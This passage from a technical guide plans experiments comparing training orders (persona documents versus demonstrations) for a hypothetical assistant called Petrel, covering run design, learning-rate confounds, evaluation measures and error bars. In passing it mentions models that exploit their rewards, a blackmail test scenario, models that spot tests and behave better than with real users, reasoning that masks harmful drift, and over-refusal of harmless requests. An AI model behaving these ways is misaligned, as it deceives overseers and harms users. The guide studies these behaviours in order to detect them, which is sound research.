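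They could also add the weight change from document training to the final model. This has strengthened character in finished chat models, but none of these studies tried it on a model that had learned to exploit its rewards. Another untested option is a final round of reinforcement learning that rewards good character, which might make the model harder to corrupt later. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained with such rewards on bad medical advice, it lost much less of its good behaviour than an earlier checkpoint given the same fine-tuning. Khursheed and colleagues describe the two models as having had equal training, but the earlier checkpoint had not been through any reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance may have come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the rewards for good character.

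## Testing one training order against another

Petrel's developers can compare training orders by training copies of one model on the same material in different orders. They need more than two copies, because if a model trained on persona documents before demonstrations behaves well, the cause could be the documents, the demonstrations or the extra training.

### Six runs from one checkpoint

Six training runs can distinguish between these explanations. They all start from the same base checkpoint and end with the same ordinary chat training, so that every finished model can hold a conversation.

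| Run | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrelated documents | Ordinary chat |
| Documents only | Persona documents | Ordinary chat |
| Demonstrations only | Unrelated documents | Demonstrations |
| Documents first | Persona documents | Demonstrations |
| Demonstrations first | Demonstrations | Persona documents |
| Mixture | Persona documents and demonstrations, shuffled | The same mixture |

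Developers can measure the effect of order by comparing the documents-first run with the demonstrations-first run, and what the documents add by comparing the documents-first run with the demonstrations-only run. If they also include the control and the documents-only run, they can tell whether the documents change what the model learns from demonstrations or just have a separate effect.

If the budget allows, two more runs are worthwhile: ordinary chat followed by persona documents, and demonstrations followed by unrelated documents. Without them, a good result for demonstrations first might be due merely to the persona documents coming last, and a bad result might be due to training a chat model on raw prose.

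The developers also need chat training that they can repeat in every run. Nutter and colleagues instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B themselves because they could not have repeated the official version's post-training on a model that had already trained on their documents.

### Matching tokens and repetitions

Nutter and colleagues wanted only the content to differ between their animal welfare documents and their control, so they trained the control on the same amount of pretraining text, 13.6 million tokens. But web text differs from model-written documents in style as well as subject. A stricter control for Petrel would use documents on an unrelated subject, such as town planning, written by the same model in the same formats and lengths.

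The choice of tokens included in the loss also matters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compared moral reflections spread throughout pretraining with the same reflections added only in midtraining. The reflections make sense only next to the documents they comment on, so the researchers repeated those documents in midtraining but computed the loss on the reflections alone. Both models therefore had the same tokens in the loss, although the late version processed some text twice.

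Suppose the plan is to train four times on 10 million tokens of Petrel documents and twice on demonstrations with 1 million tokens of replies. Every run that uses both must then have 40 million document tokens and 2 million reply tokens in the loss. The mixture should spread the repetitions over the whole run. It should also shuffle batches that each contain only documents or only demonstrations, because long documents could outweigh short replies in a shared batch.

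### Matching the learning rate

A single learning-rate schedule can favour one order. If the rate falls linearly from its peak to zero over two equally long stages, it averages 75% of the peak in the first stage and 25% in the second, so the average rate is three times as high for whichever material comes first.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that the learning rate schedule can reverse which data order works better. The researchers pretrained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then trained it on 21 billion more, including a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this second period, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it for the end, but saving it for the end was better when the rate was constant.

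The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also suggests that the effect of data order depends on the learning rate. Adding more curated data in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate stayed level until that point and then fell, but slightly hurt when the rate had been falling gradually all along. In early experiments with a gradually falling rate, Kotha and Liang found that putting the target data last was worse than spreading it evenly. These studies measured loss or general test scores, not character, but an experiment on Petrel could also mistake an effect of the learning rate for an effect of order.

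One solution is to hold the learning rate constant through both stages and lower it only during the ordinary chat training that ends every run. If documents and demonstrations need different rates, each should keep its own rate wherever it appears in the order. The developers should also repeat the main comparison with a second schedule. If a different order does better under that schedule, the first result depended partly on the learning rate.

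A developer who only wants the best recipe could instead tune the learning rate schedule separately for each order, using the same number of trials for each. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, the best schedules kept the learning rate high after the new data arrived and lowered it only in the last 10% to 40% of the remaining time.

Jiang and colleagues point out that a checkpoint from partway through a long run is not equivalent to a finished shorter run, because their learning rate always fell to a tenth of its starting value by the end of a run.

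### Why the last stage has an advantage

If a model is tested immediately after the second of two training stages, later training could have undone what it learned in the first stage but not what it learned in the second. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that their animal documents may have benefited from coming last.

The order of training can remain detectable in a model long afterwards. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of questions about different people, one set after another. A simple classifier using the model's activations could tell people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy. Training on an earlier set again moved that set to the "most recent" end of the order found in the activations. After 30 further passes over all six sets shuffled together, the classifier was still right about 63% of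 the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Later mixed training may therefore not make two orders equivalent, though this result doesn't show that models favour recent material in their answers.

The final chat stage reduces the recency advantage without removing it, so its length should vary. The developers could test each model after no ordinary chat training, after a short stage and after a long one. If the model trained on demonstrations first leads at the start but loses its lead as chat training continues, the lead came mostly from recency. If the gap stays the same, order probably had a more lasting effect.

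*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) found that when the learning rate falls in steps, the best position for important data can be well before the end of training. The model sees later data more recently, but a lower learning rate can reduce that data's effect, which is another reason to test more than one schedule.

### What to measure after every stage

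The developers should run the same tests on the starting checkpoint and after each stage. If they test only at the end, they can't tell whether the model never learned a trait or learned it and then lost it.

| Measure | Example for Petrel | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "What does Petrel do when it half-remembers a date?" | Correct answers, in several wordings |
| Open-ended answers | "When should an assistant admit doubt, and why?" | Agreement with the documents' reasons |
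| Conduct in unfamiliar tasks | Petrel's program fails a test just before a deadline | Whether it reports the failure |
| Held-out rules | A user's question rests on a mistaken assumption, a case no demonstration covers | Whether Petrel corrects it |
| General ability | Mathematics, instructions, tool calls and harmless requests | Accuracy, refusals and unreadable answers |

Unreadable answers can distort the early results. Before any dispatch demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air scored 17 points higher after training on charter documents than after training on general text. However, Baines and colleagues couldn't parse 26% of the answers after charter documents and 57% after general text. Among readable answers, the lead was about 8 points (45% against 37%). A multiple-choice format would make the stages easier to compare.

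A comparison of training orders also needs more than one measure of general ability. In the same project, document training left GLM-4.5-Air's score on a broad knowledge test almost unchanged, but the model's preferences became less consistent and it refused somewhat more harmless requests.

Some behavior appears only over several turns. Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that changes its answer when the user pushes back. For Petrel, a user could insist three times that the town hall opened in 1892.

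The tests must also stay out of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to their tests lowered the measured rate of harmful actions but did not improve the results of separate automated audits. They used models pretrained before the blackmail test became public. Developers who start from a newer checkpoint should write new scenarios, because the checkpoint's training data may include discussions of the published ones.

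### Why recall is not enough

Google DeepMind's models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. The team's documents were also better than its demonstrations at teaching models to state the traits, but less reliable at improving their behavior. A developer who judged runs only by how well the models recalled the traits would probably choose the documents-only run over the demonstrations-only run, even though the model trained only on demonstrations might behave better.

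The dispatch study has the clearest example of the problem. Baines and colleagues compared two of their charter models, one of which had seen a few demonstrations favouring profit. The two models gave similar answers to a quiz with 14 questions on each clause, to questions about how they would choose a crew, and to everyday cases, such as whether to honour a fairness policy or buy from a cheaper supplier. But only the model that had not seen the conflicting demonstrations usually followed the charter when assigning crews.

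Kutasov and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Among models trained on different collections of constitutional documents, those with better factual recall also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less often. They take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the constitution instead of memorising it.

The two results are compatible. Anthropic's models had different documents but similar chat training afterwards, so better documents could improve both recall and conduct. The dispatch models had the same documents but different demonstrations, which changed their conduct but not their knowledge. Recall is therefore a reasonable way to compare drafts of the documents when the later training is fixed, but a poor way to compare orders, because changing the order changes what follows the documents.

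Even Anthropic's models described themselves differently depending on whether the researchers asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". The difference persisted when the chat data included high-quality answers in line with the constitution, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers conclude that the model does not fully identify with the Claude persona.

Petrel's developers should ask every open-ended question in both forms and report the scores separately. They should also run the behavior tests with Petrel's name in the system prompt, with another name, and with no name. A model that admits doubt only when the prompt calls it Petrel has learned about a character without fully adopting it. Training order could plausibly affect this gap, since demonstrations show the assistant acting in the first person and documents mostly describe it from outside, but this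 is untested.

### Sampling error in the film experiments

Every score depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a sample from a much larger set that the researchers could have asked. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on that larger set. For a proportion $p$ of correct answers to $n$ independent questions, it is:

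$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Jiang and colleagues tested their models on 256 film articles with about 4.93 questions each, or roughly 1,262 questions. For the score of 45.4%:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.454 \times 0.546}{1262}} \approx 0.014$$

The standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 42.7% to 48.1%.

The questions aren't fully independent, though. A model that has learned one fact from an article about a film is more likely to have learned the others. If $m$ is the number of questions per article and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers about the same article, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly:

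$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If a model's results on questions about the same article have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 1.9 points. If the model always got all the questions about an article right or all of them wrong, the standard error would be 3.1 points, because only the 256 articles would be independent observations. In Miller's examples from real tests, accounting for such clusters multiplied the standard error by 1.1 to 3.05.

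A comparison of two scores has to allow for error in both. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. But both models answered the same questions, and they probably found many of the same ones difficult. Comparing the models question by question removes this shared variation:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

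Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same question. The table applies these formulas to two comparisons from the film experiments and gives 95% intervals for each difference, in percentage points.

| Assumption | 48.1 against 45.4 | 38.2 against 27.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent questions, no pairing | −1.2 to 6.6 | 7.4 to 14.6 |
| Independent questions, paired, $r = 0.5$ | −0.1 to 5.5 | 8.4 to 13.6 |
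| Answers about an article all right or all wrong, no pairing | −5.9 to 11.3 | 2.9 to 19.1 |

The 2.7-point gain from an extra questions-only phase could be due to the choice of questions, although a real gain is also quite plausible. The 11-point advantage of putting questions before their articles in the grouped arrangement holds even under the extreme assumption about clustering. A full analysis would need each model's result on every question to account for pairing and clustering together.

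The developers can use the same arithmetic to plan a test. They would need about 2,200 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference between scores near 50%, assuming paired answers with a correlation of 0.5. Six paraphrases of one question don't count as six independent questions.

Comparing six runs also raises the risk of false positives. There are 15 possible pairs, so testing each at the usual 5% level would produce 0.75 false positives on average even if none of the runs truly differed. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends fitting a single statistical model to all the runs and correcting for multiple comparisons. The developers should also decide in advance which comparison matters most. For a question about order, this is the comparison between documents first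 and demonstrations first.

### Variation between training runs

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models. The random seed, a number that sets the random choices in a run, can affect the order of the batches and the starting values of any new weights. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

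Suppose Petrel's scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. With three runs per order, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $3\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 2.4 points, however many questions the test contains. A gap of 2.7 points would then be weak evidence that the orders differ, though a gap of 11 points would still be convincing.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that repeated runs are rare because they are expensive. In one of their checks, Baines and colleagues repeated only the demonstration stage, starting each time from the same document-trained model. This costs less but doesn't capture variation from the document stage. If Petrel's developers can't afford three full repetitions of all six runs, they should repeat the two orders and the demonstrations-only run first, preferably on a smaller model.

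### Checking the test itself

Before comparing models, the developers should test one model twice. A model that samples its answers can give different ones each time, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this the first of several checks. Kaplan also fine-tuned models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers, to find out how large a change had to be for the test to detect it. When a test found no difference, Kaplan calculated how large a change it could have missed. Petrel's developers could likewise train copies on demonstrations in which 0%, 10% or 50% of the replies bluff, and check that the test can tell the copies apart before using it to compare training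 orders.

Kaplan's results also show that written reasoning can hide a change in a model's behavior. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, it behaved normally even after training on data in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The developers should therefore test every run with and without reasoning.

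A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would with real users. If the models from every run do this equally, their absolute scores will be too favourable, but the comparison between orders may still be sound. The problem is more serious if one run's model recognises tests more often than the others, because that run will then look better than it is. Training on persona documents that describe safety evaluations could have this effect.

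To reduce this problem, Google DeepMind checked how realistic its scenarios were at the start of each automated audit. Kaplan compared questions that looked more and less like tests. The most test-like questions showed no less change than the others, but Kaplan could not rule out that looking like a test had an effect. Petrel's developers can make the same comparison for each run and count how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested. A low count is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the tests, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

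### From symptom to next test

The causes in this table are the most likely ones, and the suggested tests can distinguish them from other explanations.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Low document loss but poor recall | The model links facts to the surrounding text instead of their subject | Ask in several wordings, then try varied documents or practice questions in a small run |
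| Good recall but poor conduct | The demonstrations are unclear or contradict the documents | Audit the demonstrations, and test cases where rival motives lead to different actions |
| Good answers about "Petrel" but not about "you" | The model has not applied the description to itself | Repeat the conduct tests with and without the name |
| Good conduct in chat but not with tools | The demonstrations cover only chat | Put the same dilemma in both formats |
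| Apparent refusal to use a tool | The model has forgotten how to call tools | Give it a harmless task that needs the same tool |
| Warnings attached to every answer | The training data overuses one pattern | Count the pattern in the data, and retrain with plain answers mixed in |
| Held-out rules weaken during the demonstrations | The demonstrations are too narrow | Test each rule at several checkpoints, and add worked examples |
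| A trait fades during ordinary chat training | Forgetting, or chat data that opposes the trait | Compare with the control, and inspect the chat data for contrary replies |
| The better order changes with the schedule | The learning rate favours one stage | Repeat both orders at a constant rate |
| No difference between any of the runs | The test is too small or insensitive | Test copies with a known share of bad demonstrations |

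The developers should rule out problems with answer format and general ability first, because these can imitate several of the others.
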